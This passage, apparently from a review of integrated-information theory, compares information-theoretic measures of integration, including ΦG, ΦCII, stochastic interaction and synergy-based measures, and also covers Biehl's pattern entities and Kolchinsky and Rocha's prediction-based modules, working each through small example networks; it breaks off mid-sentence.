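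The choice of which arrows to delete determines the surface. If one deletes every arrow from the first step to the second, the divergence is I(X;Y). If one deletes a single arrow, it is the transfer entropy, which measures how much one unit's past adds to the prediction of another unit's future when the pasts of all the other units are already available. Deleting all the arrows between parts gives geometric integrated information, ΦG:

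ΦG = min D(p‖q), over all q with q(Yᵢ|X) = q(Yᵢ|Xᵢ) for every part i

The disconnected model for ΦG keeps each part's arrows to its own future and lets the parts' next states depend on each other in any way the condition allows. ΦG is a divergence, so it can't be negative. It also can't exceed I(X;Y), which is the divergence from the nearest distribution in which the two steps are independent, because the surface for ΦG contains all such distributions. Stochastic interaction uses a smaller surface, on which the parts' next states must also be independent given the present state. The coin-toss pair lies on the larger surface but not on the smaller one. Amari, Tsuchiya and Oizumi (2017), in *Geometry of Information Integration*, extended the comparison to four measures and found that they form a hierarchy.

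Langer and Ay (2020), in *Complexity as Causal Information Integration*, object that ΦG's surface is too large because some points on it do not correspond to any network produced just by removing connections. (They call this measure ΦCIS and use the name ΦG for a different one.) For example, suppose that at each step unit 2 shows a fresh coin toss, and unit 1 shows the same toss unless both units were on at the previous step, in which case it shows the opposite. Unit 1 then depends on unit 2's earlier state. But each unit on its own is on half the time whatever the previous state was, so the pair satisfies ΦG's condition and scores 0.

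Their alternative, causal information integration or ΦCII, allows the parts' next states to be related only through a hidden outside influence W that reaches them all:

q(x,y) = p(x) × Σ q(w) × q(y₁|x₁,w) × … × q(yₙ|xₙ,w), summed over w

ΦCII = min D(p‖q), over all q of this form

The measure deletes the arrows between units and keeps each unit's arrow to itself, the correlations in the present state, and the outside influence W. It is 0 for the coin-toss pair, because the coin can serve as W, and about 0.42 bits for the pair with the exception if all starting states are equally frequent. An outside signal can make the units match in the three states where they should, but their responses must then also match in the fourth state, where they should differ.

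Allowing for an outside influence can lower the measured integration even when the real system has no such influence. For the swap pair with equally frequent starting states, one permitted model has no arrows between the units, but a shared coin toss determines whether both keep their states (heads) or both flip them (tails). Heads gives the same result as swapping from 00 and 11, and tails does from 01 and 10. The model therefore gives the right next state half the time, so its divergence from the real swap pair is log₂ (1 ÷ 1/2) = 1 bit. No permitted model comes closer, so ΦCII is 1 bit instead of 2.

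Langer and Ay therefore define a further measure, ΦT, for cases in which one knows the outside influence:

ΦT = Σ I(Yᵢ; X without Xᵢ | Xᵢ, W)

Each term is the information that the other units' present states add about unit i's next state when unit i's own present state and W are already known. ΦCII is provably never larger than ΦT. Without outside influence, ΦT equals stochastic interaction, which is 2 bits for the swap pair.

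Four pairs of units show the differences. The last column is an example from Oizumi, Tsuchiya and Amari in which both units turn on if exactly one of them was on before (an XOR gate). Starting states are equally frequent in the last two columns.

| Measure (bits) | Equal units that keep their state | Shared coin toss | Swap pair | XOR pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I(X;Y), whole system | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
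| Whole-minus-sum | −1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Stochastic interaction | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Φ* | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| ΦG | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ΦCII | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The XOR pair casts doubt on the upper limit. Its stochastic interaction is 2 bits, although the whole system carries only 1, and no outside influence inflates the figure. Determining either unit's next state requires the other's current state, but both units then show the same result, so the whole carries that bit only once. Langer and Ay report that Kanwal, Grochow and Ay used an example of this kind in 2017 to question the limit. Langer and Ay still want the limit where there may be an unknown outside influence, since a system in which nothing passes between steps should score 0.

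Which measure is right depends on what one knows about the system's surroundings. IIT's networks exclude shared noise, so in them stochastic interaction counts only real influences between units. A recording from part of a brain almost certainly includes the effects of unrecorded inputs. ΦG and ΦCII guard against mistaking those effects for integration, but they may miss some real integration.

### Tegmark's 420 measures

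Tegmark tried to narrow the field by listing the choices that go into a measure. He treats the system as two parts and asks how well two separate transition tables, one for each part, can stand in for the table of the whole. Answering this takes four decisions:

| Decision | Options |
|---|---|
| How to find the two separate tables | 5: replace the other part with noise, using equal or observed weights; or take the best fit with the present state unknown, with it known, or on average over known states |
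| Which distributions to compare | 4: both steps together, the next state, the next state of one part, or the previous state of one part |
| What to assume about the present state | 3: its observed distribution, a separate distribution for each part, or the exact state |
| How to measure the difference | 7: Kullback–Leibler divergence and six other distances |

This makes 5 × 4 × 3 × 7 = 420 combinations, but most of them are always zero, undefined or the same as another. For example, the best fit on average is identical to the best fit with the state unknown. If the distance is Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual choice, 21 options are left. Tegmark prefers that distance partly because it is the only one for which he could derive a formula for the best fit.

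He then requires that a measure never be negative, stay finite for continuous quantities, be zero when the parts evolve separately, and not be zero for every system without noise. The fourth requirement rules out the best fit for a known state, because the present state of a system without noise fixes the next one, and two separate tables can then match that next state perfectly. (The 2026 version of φs is zero for such systems by design.) Whole-minus-sum information fails the first and third requirements, as the pair of equal units shows.

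Seven measures remain: stochastic interaction, its version for a single known state, Φ*, the 2014 measure of IIT, and three new hybrids that take the smaller of a loss about the past and a loss about the future. The 2014 measure and one of the hybrids still fail for continuous quantities, so the list partly reflects judgement about which failures matter. ΦG was excluded from the start because its disconnected model allows dependence between the parts and so does not split into two separate tables.

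Of the remaining measures, stochastic interaction and Φ* gave similar values in 3,000 randomly generated examples. They can differ greatly when shared noise is stronger than the influences between the parts. This is common in recordings, which are the data the statistical view is meant to handle, so the choice between the two measures matters most there.

### Six measures on the same networks

Mediano and colleagues compared whole-minus-sum information, stochastic interaction, Φ* and ΦG with integrated synergy, which counts only information that the parts provide jointly, and causal density, the average transfer entropy between pairs of parts. Each unit in their simulations had a continuous value, and its next value was a weighted sum of present values plus Gaussian noise. They applied every measure to the same cuts, which divide a network into two equal halves, and took the smallest loss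 without normalising it. Differences in the results therefore come from the formulas and not from the choice of partition.

They looked for what they call dynamical complexity, in which a system behaves as one while its parts remain distinct. By this standard a measure should rise as connections become stronger and fall as the units receive more of the same noise. A network of two units already separated the six measures:

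| Measure | Effect of more shared noise, two units | Overall assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-minus-sum | Falls, then becomes negative | Erratic |
| Stochastic interaction | Rises without limit | Mostly reflects shared noise |
| Φ* | Falls to zero | Reflects both distinctness and integration |
| ΦG | None | Mostly reflects connection strength |
| Integrated synergy | Falls to zero | Reflects both |
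| Causal density | Falls to zero | Reflects both |

The result for ΦG is a failure only by this standard. The disconnected model for ΦG allows dependence between the parts' next states so that shared noise will not affect the value. Someone who wants to measure only the influences between parts could count that as a success.

The main comparison used six networks of eight units, scaled to the same overall connection strength and with no shared noise. Two came from an earlier search for networks with high whole-minus-sum information, one with weighted connections and one with unweighted connections. The others were a one-way ring, a two-way ring, a small-world network (the two-way ring with two long-range connections added) and a fully connected network.

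| Measures | Ranking, from highest to lowest |
|---|---|
| ΦG, integrated synergy | One-way ring, weighted, two-way ring, small-world, unweighted, fully connected |
| Whole-minus-sum, Φ* | One-way ring, weighted, unweighted, small-world, two-way ring, fully connected |
| Stochastic interaction, causal density | Weighted, one-way ring, unweighted, two-way ring, small-world, fully connected |

All six measures rank the same two networks highest and the fully connected network last. But a standard index of small-world structure, which many network scientists associate with complexity, ranks the one-way ring last. The ranking also depends on the overall strength of the connections. When they are weaker, the two networks from the earlier search have the highest whole-minus-sum information, as they were designed to.

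Whole-minus-sum information and Φ* ranked the six networks identically, but only whole-minus-sum information can be negative. The two also responded in opposite ways to shared noise. When Mediano and colleagues generated random networks of different densities, adding shared noise lowered whole-minus-sum information, integrated synergy and causal density but raised stochastic interaction and Φ*. The three measures they recommend for further development, Φ*, integrated synergy and causal density, therefore did not all respond in the same way. Every measure except ΦG was highest at an intermediate density, partly because the scaling weakens each connection as the number of connections grows.

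These results cover only linear systems with Gaussian noise, and real neurons often behave otherwise. The measures also require a system's statistics to stay the same throughout the recording. This is hard to guarantee for a long recording, but a short one may miss states the system would eventually enter.

### Integration in agents that learn to predict

Another test is whether integration rises as a system gets better at a task. Langer, van Oostrum and Ay (2024, revised 2026) ran this test on simulated agents on a racetrack in *Integrated Information in the Active Inference Framework*. Each agent had two sensors that detected walls, and it could move forward fast, move forward slowly, or turn left or right. It learned by active inference, in which an agent builds an internal model of its surroundings and uses that model to interpret its sensors and choose its actions. The agent tries to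 keep its free energy low, which in this experiment means giving a high probability to what it senses next.

The internal models had two, three or four binary nodes, as IIT's calculations required too much computation for larger models. For each size, Langer and colleagues ran 1,000 agents for 50,000 steps and analysed the second half of each run. They calculated ΦT, with the agent's own actions as the outside influence, along with φs and two broader IIT measures, Φ3.0 from 2014 and Φ4.0 from 2023.

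Agents with lower free energy tended to have higher ΦT, and the relationship grew stronger with the number of nodes. With four nodes, the rank correlation was strongly negative. The trend was similar but weaker for Φ3.0. Since IIT's measures apply to single states, Langer and colleagues also compared them with how unexpected each observation was. These correlations were between 0 and −0.3 for Φ3.0, between 0 and −0.2 for Φ4.0, and about 0 for φs. Langer and colleagues conclude that good prediction may be associated with integrated information, but not necessarily with the amount of consciousness as IIT defines it.

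Good prediction was also at most weakly related to success on the track. The correlation between free energy and success rate, the share of time an agent spent clear of the walls, was between 0.01 and −0.11, depending on the number of nodes. A few agents had very low free energy although they were stuck almost all the time, presumably because an agent against a wall can easily predict what it will sense next. When Langer and colleagues left out agents with a success rate below 2%, the correlation strengthened to between −0.2 and −0.31. They had also made the task easier by supplying the link between internal states and sensor readings. Agents that had to learn everything at once usually ended up repeating a single turn.

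ΦT also adds up the influences between all the nodes, rather than measuring the loss at the weakest cut. Two separate swap pairs, taken together as four units, would have a ΦT of 4 bits, even though a cut between the pairs loses no information. The correlation with free energy is therefore evidence that the internal nodes of agents that predict well influence one another more, but those nodes could still belong to two or more separate systems.

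## The synergy view: information must come together, not merely cross between parts

Whole-minus-sum information, stochastic interaction and the 2023 version of φs all give the noiseless swap pair the maximum score of 2, because they count whatever passes from one part to another. Virgil Griffith has argued since 2014 that a system can pass information between its parts without integrating it. On this view, information is integrated only if one has to combine at least two sources to obtain it. Information theorists call this synergy. The swap pair has no synergy, and some networks that score zero under IIT have a good deal of it.

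### Whole minus union

A whole is proverbially more than the sum of its parts. Griffith and Koch (2012), in *Quantifying synergistic mutual information*, replace "sum" with "union", because a sum counts repeated information twice. In one of their examples, two inputs determine a letter and a digit, worth 1 bit each. Either input reveals the letter by itself, but the digit takes both. The whole carries 2 bits and each input carries 1, so whole minus sum is zero and the digit disappears from the result. The union counts the letter once, which leaves 2 − 1 = 1 bit of synergy:

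synergy = I(X₁,…,Xₙ; Y) − I∪(X₁,…,Xₙ; Y)

To calculate the union information I∪, suppose one knows how each source relates to the target Y but not how the sources combine. Many joint distributions fit that knowledge. The union distribution is the one in which the sources together carry the least information about the target:

p∪ = the q that minimises I(X₁,…,Xₙ; Y), subject to q(Xᵢ,Y) = p(Xᵢ,Y) for every i

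An XOR gate is the standard example. Its two inputs are independent fair coins, and its output is on if exactly one input is on. The inputs together determine the output, so the whole carries 1 bit of information about it. But given either input alone, the output is still equally likely to be on or off, so the four combinations of that input and the output each have probability 1/4. Three independent fair coins have the same pairwise probabilities and carry no information about one another. The union information is therefore 0, and the synergy is 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

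For the swap pair, the sources are the two units' past states and the target is the pair's present state. The present state determines both past states, so only the actual distribution satisfies the constraints. The union information is therefore 2 bits and the synergy is 0. The synergy stays at 0 when copying is unreliable, because the two streams remain independent, so the noisy swap pair that scored 0.395 ibits under IIT also has no synergy.

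### The case against the 2008 measure

In 2014, Griffith used this idea to define a measure called ψ (psi). It is the information that the past carries about the current state, minus the largest union information that the parts of any partition can supply. He proposed it to fix three problems with Balduzzi and Tononi's 2008 measure.

First, the 2008 measure can exceed the entropy of the whole system. Suppose unit 1 is an OR gate reading both units, unit 2 copies unit 1, and the pair is now in state 10. The previous state must have been 01. Considered separately, unit 1 being on gives a 1/3 chance that it was off before, while unit 2's current state gives no information about its previous one, so the chance that it was on is 1/2. Multiplying these gives 01 a probability of 1/6, so the loss is log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits, in a system with only 2 bits of entropy.

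Second, duplicating a computation can lower the score. A pair made of an AND gate and a unit that is always off has an average score of 0.5 bits. Replacing the always-off unit with another AND gate that has the same inputs as the first lowers the average to 0.189 bits.

The third problem concerns a ring of four units that copy one another, which scores 2 bits. Griffith compared it with a network in which every unit takes input from all four, and the units need at least four, three, two and one active inputs, respectively, to turn on. That network averages only 1.65 bits, although its units cooperate more and differ more from one another.

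Griffith did not choose a formula for the union in 2014, so he could only give ranges for ψ. It was between 0 and 1 bit for the ring and between 0.78 and 1 bit for the threshold network, so he could not tell which was higher. He also conceded that copying might sensibly count as "mildly integrative", but thought that partitioning forces a choice between no integration and the maximum.

### Leaving the present whole

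The 2026 paper adopts the union distribution above and adapts it to IIT 4.0. IIT cuts the past, present and future states. Griffith cuts only the past and future and treats the present state as a single target, arguing that a system at its current moment should count as one thing.

Synergy also cannot exceed the system's total intrinsic information, because it is what remains of that total after a subtraction. The loss caused by a partition can be larger than the total. Suppose three OR gates each read all three units and are now in state 000. The previous state must have been 000, which gives 3 ibits of intrinsic information. If every unit is cut off from the other two, each stays off only if both of its noisy inputs are off. That has probability 1/4 per unit and 1/64 for all three, so the loss is log₂ 64 = 6 ibits, twice the total. The 2025 version of IIT, set out in *Intrinsic Cause–Effect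 Power*, caps such values.

IIT scores single states, so Griffith also defines synergy into a state s. For each past state a, one subtracts the union distribution's contribution from the actual one, and then takes the largest result:

synergy into s = max over a of { p(a|s) log₂ [p(a|s)/p(a)] − p∪(a|s) log₂ [p∪(a|s)/p∪(a)] }

If an XOR gate is on, two past states are possible, each with probability 1/2 instead of the usual 1/4. The first term is 1/2 × log₂ 2 = 0.5. Under the union distribution, all four past states keep probability 1/4, so the second term is 0 and the synergy is 0.5.

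Treating the present state as a whole can hide an XOR gate's synergy, however. If unit 1 is an XOR gate and unit 2 is always off, the synergy is 1 bit in the ordinary Shannon version. If unit 2 instead keeps its own state, the synergy drops to zero, although the XOR gate still combines the same two inputs. Unit 2's present state now reveals its past state, which together with the XOR output reveals unit 1's past state. Every noiseless network in which each present state has only one possible predecessor has zero synergy from the past, whatever its wiring. Measuring synergy into each present unit separately would detect the XOR again, but Griffith rejects this because it would not treat the system as a whole and could count the same synergy more than once.

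### How far the verdicts differ

Griffith compared the measures on networks of two noiseless units, which can be divided into parts in only one way. In the table, the first word is unit 1's rule and the second is unit 2's. A GET unit copies the other unit's state, a KEEP unit holds its own, and a ZERO unit is always off. The values cover only the cause side and are averaged over states, so they are not full φs values.

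| Network | 2008 | 2014 | 2023 | Synergy into the state | Shannon synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP-KEEP | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GET-GET (swap pair) | 2.000 | 2.000 | 2.000 | 0 | 0 |
| AND-GET | 1.189 | 2.207 | 0.750 | 0 | 0 |
| AND-OR | 0.877 | 1.623 | 0 | 0.750 | 1.000 |
| XOR-ZERO | 1.000 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| XOR-KEEP | 1.000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| XOR-XOR | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 1.000 |

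(The 2025 version of IIT gives zero throughout, because a network without noise leaves itself no alternatives.)

AND-OR shows the sharpest reversal. Its zero under the 2023 measure comes from one-way cuts. If both units are off now, both were off before. The AND gate would then have stayed off whatever the OR gate did, so cutting its input from the OR gate loses nothing. In state 11, both were on before, and the OR gate would have stayed on whatever the AND gate did, so cutting its input from the AND gate loses nothing either. The synergy appears in state 01, where only the OR gate is on. Exactly one unit must have been on before, but neither unit's past state alone makes 01 any more or less likely.

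The 2014 measure averages 2.207 for AND-GET, which exceeds the system's two-bit entropy. Griffith likens this to exceeding the speed of light. The analogy is a little strong, since the measure is a distance between distributions and its designers deliberately left standard information theory. When the comparison includes both past and future, AND-GET scores 0.958 under the 2014 measure, and the swap pair falls from 2 to 0.

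### Irreducible to what?

Griffith traces the disagreement to two meanings of "irreducible". A system is spatially irreducible if one cannot account for it by treating its parts in isolation. It is information-theoretically irreducible if one cannot account for it by adding up separate streams of information. The swap pair, with its two separate streams, is irreducible only in the first sense.

Griffith argues for the second sense with a thought experiment about a brain whose two identical hemispheres only copy their states back and forth. He doubts that such a brain would have a single conscious experience, because there is no place where the information comes together. A defender of IIT could reply that each hemisphere's next state depends wholly on the other hemisphere, so neither accounts for even its own future. Griffith accepts this as a coherent sense of irreducibility but considers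 his own deeper.

The example doesn't isolate the point very well. Hemispheres that only copy also process nothing internally, and someone might deny them an experience for that reason alone. A better test would use two hemispheres that each process a lot internally but exchange only copies.

Griffith also argues from complexity, which he takes to combine interdependence with diversity. A ring of three copying units scores 2 on the cause side of the 2023 measure and has no synergy. Three units that each read all three units, with thresholds of one, two and three, score 0 on the 2023 measure and 0.604 on synergy. These results support synergy as a measure of complexity, but they are weaker evidence that it measures what holds a system together, since a simple system could still be tightly bound.

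Even within the synergy view, the amount of irreducible information depends on which parts are allowed. Griffith and Harel (2013), in *Irreducibility is Minimum Synergy Among Parts*, describe three inputs that determine two bits, one the XOR of inputs 1 and 2 and the other the XOR of inputs 2 and 3. No single input provides any information about these bits, so both are irreducible to single inputs. The best division into non-overlapping parts provides 1 bit, leaving 1 bit irreducible. The overlapping parts {1,2} and {2,3} provide both bits, leaving none irreducible. In 2014, Griffith listed the preference for non-overlapping parts among the things that still needed to be justified in a measure of consciousness.

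### Is the synergy of copying really zero?

Synergy is one component of partial information decomposition, a framework that Paul Williams and Randall Beer introduced in 2010. For two sources, the framework splits the information about a target into redundant information (which either source supplies), unique information (which only one supplies) and synergy. It does not determine how large each part is. In *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026) count at least 19 proposals for calculating the sizes and find no consensus.

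Researchers disagree most about a target that copies two independent bits, which is the structure of the swap pair. The two sources together carry 2 bits about the target, and each alone carries 1. If r bits are redundant, each source has 1 − r unique bits, so the synergy must be 2 − r − 2(1 − r) = r. Any measure that assigns redundancy to copying must therefore assign an equal amount of synergy. Williams and Beer's original measure gives 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy. Griffith and Koch call this "palpably strange", as the two wires do not touch.

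Other researchers defend some redundancy here. If the names of the states do not matter, the target is a single variable with four values, and nothing in it marks one bit as belonging to one source. Liardi and colleagues report a theorem that, given two basic axioms, no decomposition for three or more sources can be unaffected by renaming states, keep every piece non-negative and always give zero redundancy when a target copies independent sources. The theorem does not refute Griffith's measures, which need only the whole and the union, but it weakens the claim that zero is the natural answer. If names do not matter, the swap pair and the keep pair must score the same, because swapping only renames the joint states. Proponents of IIT can reject the premise that names do not matter, because in IIT it matters which unit is in which state.

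Another criticism of the union distribution is that it creates artificial correlations between sources. In AND-OR, for example, the two past states are independent, and each carries half a bit of information about the present. The union distribution makes the two states always equal, so their half-bits coincide and the union information is 0.5 bits, leaving 1 bit of synergy. Counting the half-bits separately would raise the union information to 1 bit and reduce the synergy to 0.5 bits.

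### Combining past and future

IIT takes the smaller of the cause-side and effect-side values, and Griffith proposes four ways to bring in both directions:

| Measure | What it counts about the present state |
|---|---|
| 1 | The smaller of two synergies, one among parts of the past and one among parts of the future |
| 2 | Information that no single part of the past or future supplies |
| 3 | Information that no part supplies from its own past and future together |
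| 4 | Information that is missing if one leaves out any part of the past or future |

Measure 1 is the closest to the full φs, and it gave zero on every example Griffith tried, which is why his main table covers only the cause side. The zeros follow from the definition because, without noise, the present state fixes each part of the next state, so the union distribution is again the actual one and the future side has no synergy. Griffith questions why under IIT no noiseless system should count as integrated, but the measure he designed to match IIT is also zero for all of them.

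Measure 3 avoids this. It gives 0.5 for XOR-XOR and 0.125 for AND-OR, and the swap pair is still 0. However, AND-OR's Shannon synergy on this measure is zero, so the state-by-state version can be positive even where the sources supply everything separately. Measure 3 also gives the three threshold units described earlier a lower value (0.236) than a less varied set with thresholds of one, two and one (0.299). Measure 2 counts synergy between a single part's past and future, which some may find too loose. Measure 4 is the strictest and is zero for all noiseless systems. Measures 2 and 4 need a union over at least four sources, and calculating that reliably is still a research problem.

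### Separating transfer from synergy

Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a unified taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition*, prefer to keep both senses. Their method classifies information by how two units hold it before and after a step: redundantly, uniquely in unit 1, uniquely in unit 2, or synergistically. Combining the four possibilities before the step with the four after it gives 16 kinds of information. For example, information that moves from unit 1 alone to unit 2 alone is transfer.

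They illustrate the method with three pairs, each starting from two fair coins. All three have a whole-minus-sum information of 1 bit:

| Pair | Where the bit goes | Shannon synergy from the past |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 2 copies unit 1, and unit 1 becomes random | From one unit to the other | 0 |
| Unit 1 takes the XOR of both, and unit 2 becomes random | From the two jointly to one unit | 1 |
| Both become random, but whether they match stays the same | It stays in the two jointly | 1 |

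IIT's networks exclude the third pair, because its next states depend on each other within a single time step.

*Beyond integrated information* (Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the work, checked which kinds of information each measure detects. Whole-minus-sum information, causal density and ΦG all respond to pure transfer. Griffith's ψ does not, because it is positive only if the units held the information synergistically at the first step. The disagreement over the swap pair is thus partly about whether transfer should count as integration, and one can report the amounts of transfer and synergy separately.

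The decomposition also suggests how to correct the negative values of whole-minus-sum information. Adding back the information that both units hold before and after the step gives a revised measure, ΦR. This measure is 0 for the equal units that keep their state. It is still 2 bits for the swap pair, because ΦR includes information transferred between units. In a simulation of whole-brain activity, Mediano and colleagues calculated both measures for pairs of regions as they strengthened the connections between regions. Near the strength at which the model best fits recordings from awake people, whole-minus-sum information became sharply negative and ΦR peaked. These figures still depend on which definition of redundancy is chosen, although the main results held under a second definition.

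## Two views that need no consciousness: units as patterns in a history, and as modules that predict well

The measures described so far take a fixed set of units and score how strongly it is integrated. But some things that people count as one system don't stay within a fixed set. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells switch on and off depending on the states of their neighbours. A small shape called a glider occupies different cells as it travels across the grid, so no fixed set of cells is the glider. Living organisms raise the same difficulty because they replace the molecules they consist of.

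Two proposals define what counts as a unit without any theory of consciousness. One identifies units among the events of a single history. The other divides a network into the modules that a modeller with limited data should treat separately.

### Patterns whose parts make each other likely

*Specific and Complete Local Integration of Patterns in Bayesian Networks* (Biehl, Ikegami and Polani, 2017) starts from a complete history of a network, meaning the value of every variable at every time step. A pattern is any selection of these values, such as "unit 1 is on at step 1 and unit 2 is off at step 3". Most patterns are arbitrary, like half a soap bubble together with a rock on the ground. The paper calls the patterns that form one thing entities, and its guiding idea is that each part of an entity makes the rest more likely. For example, half a soap bubble lasts only a split second, so one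 half is nearly always found with the other.

Defining units as patterns suits things that move or change their parts. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Towards information based spatiotemporal patterns as a foundation for agent representation*, argues that any account of agents must allow for metabolism, movement and "counterfactual variation", meaning that a variable may belong to an organism in one history and to nothing in another.

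To test a pattern, one divides it into blocks and compares its probability with the probability it would have if the blocks were independent. The result is the specific local integration:

specific local integration = log₂ p(pattern) − Σ log₂ p(block)

Specific local integration is "specific" because it depends on the chosen partition, and "local" because it concerns particular values instead of an average. The complete local integration is the smallest value of this quantity over all partitions into two or more blocks. A pattern is an entity if this minimum is above zero.

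With n blocks, the specific local integration can be at most −(n − 1) log₂ p(pattern). It reaches this limit when no block ever occurs without the others, so the highest scores go to rare patterns whose blocks always occur together. The value can be negative when a pattern occurs with one block missing more often than it occurs in full. Suppose a pattern of three blocks occurs in full one time in ten, and otherwise exactly one block is missing, with each block missing equally often. Each block then has a probability of 0.7, and the value is log₂ (0.1 ÷ 0.343), or about −1.78 bits.

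### Why cuts into two parts are not enough

If every part only had to make the rest more likely, it would be enough to check all the cuts into two blocks. Biehl and colleagues considered this version but found the restriction to two blocks arbitrary, since a pattern might turn out to consist of three independent parts. An example with three binary variables shows that the restriction can also change the verdict. The probabilities are:

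- 0.12 for 111
- 0.09 for each pattern with two ones
- 0.20 for each pattern with a single one
- 0.01 for 000

Each variable is on half the time, and any two are on together with probability 0.12 + 0.09 = 0.21.

| Cut | Probability of 111 if the blocks were independent | Specific local integration of 111 | Average over all patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| One variable from the other two | 0.5 × 0.21 = 0.105 | 0.19 bits | 0.217 bits |
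| All three apart | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 | −0.06 bits | 0.235 bits |

Pattern 111 passes the test for every cut into two, because its actual probability of 0.12 is above 0.105. It fails when all three variables are separated, so it is not an entity. The results differ because any two of the variables are both on with probability 0.21, below the 0.25 expected if they were independent. A cut into two keeps one such pair together, so the figure of 0.105 already includes that pair's low probability.

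According to the exact rule in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (Biehl, 2018), dividing a block further adds that block's own specific local integration to the total. Here the pair contributes log₂ (0.21 ÷ 0.25), or about −0.25 bits, which lowers the total from 0.19 to −0.06 bits.

The averaged quantity in the last column never falls in this way. When the cut separates every variable, this average is the total correlation, which is the sum of the variables' separate entropies minus their joint entropy. Dividing a block further adds the average of the block's own specific local integration, which is the mutual information between its pieces. Mutual information can't be negative, so the average stays the same or rises with every further division. If the values aren't normalised, some cut into two parts therefore always gives the smallest average. Judging single patterns requires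 checking the finer partitions as well.

The test also differs slightly from the idea behind it. Suppose two variables are fair coins and a third is their XOR. Any two of them are independent, so no variable alone makes another more likely. But the pattern 000 has probability 1/4, while multiplying the probabilities of its parts gives 1/8 under every partition, so the pattern is an entity with a value of 1 bit. Purely synergistic patterns count as entities because each variable only has to be made more likely by all the others together.

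### The disintegration theorem

The criterion tests one pattern at a time, but the disintegration theorem, the main result of the 2017 paper, connects it to the history as a whole. One calculates the specific local integration of every partition of a complete history, including the one that leaves it undivided, and then removes every partition that has a finer version with the same or a lower value. According to the theorem, the remaining partitions consist entirely of entities and single variables, and every entity in the history appears in at least one of them.

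Both parts of the theorem follow from the rule for dividing blocks. If a block in a remaining partition were not an entity, one could divide it without raising the total, so the partition would already have been removed from the list. Conversely, any entity is a block in the partition that puts each variable outside it in a block of its own. The only way to refine this partition is to divide the entity, which raises the total, so the partition stays on the list.

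The theorem can also be read in terms of codes. An efficient code describes an event of probability p in about −log₂ p bits. Specific local integration is then the number of bits saved by describing the pattern as a whole instead of block by block, and an entity is a pattern that takes fewer bits to describe whole than in any set of pieces. The lowest partitions on the list give the shortest description of the history of any that treat its blocks as independent, and dividing their blocks further would make that description longer.

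This reading does not show that entities are the right units. Biehl and colleagues say their case for the criterion rests on intuition. They would prefer to justify it with a problem to which entities are the best solution, just as mutual information gives the capacity of a communication channel, but they don't know of one.

### What the small examples yielded

Checking all partitions takes so much computation that the examples have stayed small. In the simplest example, all variables are independent, and no pattern larger than a single variable is an entity.

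In the keep pair, each unit holds its own state. Over three time steps, the pair has six variables, which allow 203 partitions, and four possible histories, each with probability 1/4. In every history, the undivided partition and the partition that separates the two units have a value of 0. The undivided one is crossed out because the other is finer. The remaining 201 partitions have values from 1 to 4 bits.

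Each history contains eight entities, each with a value of 1 bit. Each unit has four of them, one covering all three steps and three covering two steps each. No entity includes both units, as expected, since the units never interact. One of each unit's two-step entities skips the middle step, so it disappears and then reappears. Biehl finds this counterintuitive and leaves open whether it is due to the small size of the example.

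The swap pair, in which each unit takes on the other's previous state, gives the same eight entities in a different arrangement. A value that starts in unit 1 moves to unit 2 and then back, so each entity alternates between the units. Each history consists of two such strands, and cutting between them gives a value of 0. On this view, the swap pair is therefore two things, which agrees with Griffith's verdict but not with the 2023 version of IIT.

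The last example adds noise to the keep pair. Its joint state stays the same with probability 0.97 and changes to each of the other three states with probability 0.01. (IIT's networks exclude this system because the two units change together far more often than independent units would.) All 64 histories are now possible, and different histories contain different entities. If nothing changes during the three steps, the original eight entities remain and are more than ten times as strong as any other. One unit holding its state from one step to the next scores 0.971 bits. The pattern of both units holding their states scores only 0.014 bits, but this is above zero, so it is an entity too.

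Some of the weak entities move from one unit to the other, as the definition was meant to allow. But neither unit influences the other in this network, so the apparent movement reflects only the units' tendency to change at the same time. Biehl treats such cases as a challenge to the definition.

Another difficulty is that entities overlap, since an entity that covers three steps contains others that cover two. Biehl next wanted to define what an entity perceives and does, but found that overlap leaves its perceptions without a unique definition. A possible remedy is to accept only the partition with the lowest specific local integration in each history. For the keep pair without noise, this leaves two entities, one for each unit.

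The remedy is fragile, however, because an undivided history always has a value of 0. If every cut has a positive value, even a tiny one, the rule selects the whole history as a single entity. When the noisy pair goes through three steps without a change, the cut between the units has a value of about 0.029 bits. This small dependence would be enough to merge the two entities into one.

### Modules that predict best from limited data

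Biehl and colleagues speculate that people may divide history into many separate things partly because smaller models are faster to learn. They take the point about learning from Kolchinsky and Rocha (2011), who based a criterion for modules on it in *Prediction and Modularity in Dynamical Systems*.

Kolchinsky and Rocha imagine a modeller who has seen N transitions of a network and wants to predict the next one. For each partition, the modeller can learn a separate model of each block, which predicts the block's next state from its own present state. The best partition is the one whose models have the lowest expected error, or risk. The risk is the divergence of the models' predictions from the true transition probabilities, and for large N it is approximately

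risk ≈ stochastic interaction + d / 2N

where d is the number of parameters the modeller has to estimate. Stochastic interaction is the uncertainty that separate models add by ignoring the influences between blocks, and no amount of data removes it. The other term is the error that comes from estimating d numbers from N observations.

Stochastic interaction cannot select modules by itself. It is zero for the undivided network, and dividing a block never lowers it, so no partition can score better than the undivided network. Other researchers had normalised the measure to deal with this, which Kolchinsky and Rocha consider ad hoc. Their own penalty on large blocks follows from the aim of predicting well.

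The penalty can be very large because it depends on the size of the state space. For a block of k binary units, an unrestricted transition table has 2ᵏ rows. The 2ᵏ probabilities in each row must add up to 1, which leaves 2ᵏ − 1 of them free. A table for ten units therefore has 1,024 × 1,023 = 1,047,552 free parameters, while two separate tables for five units each have 2 × 32 × 31 = 1,984 in total.

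Suppose that separating the two halves adds 0.1 nats of error per step. (A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) Two modules then score better under the formula until the modeller has seen about 5.2 million transitions. An hour of recording at one state per millisecond provides 3.6 million, so the modeller should still treat the halves separately, even though they influence each other.

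These figures depend on the kind of model. If the modeller already knows that the units are independent of one another given the previous state, as IIT assumes, each unit needs only one probability per present state:

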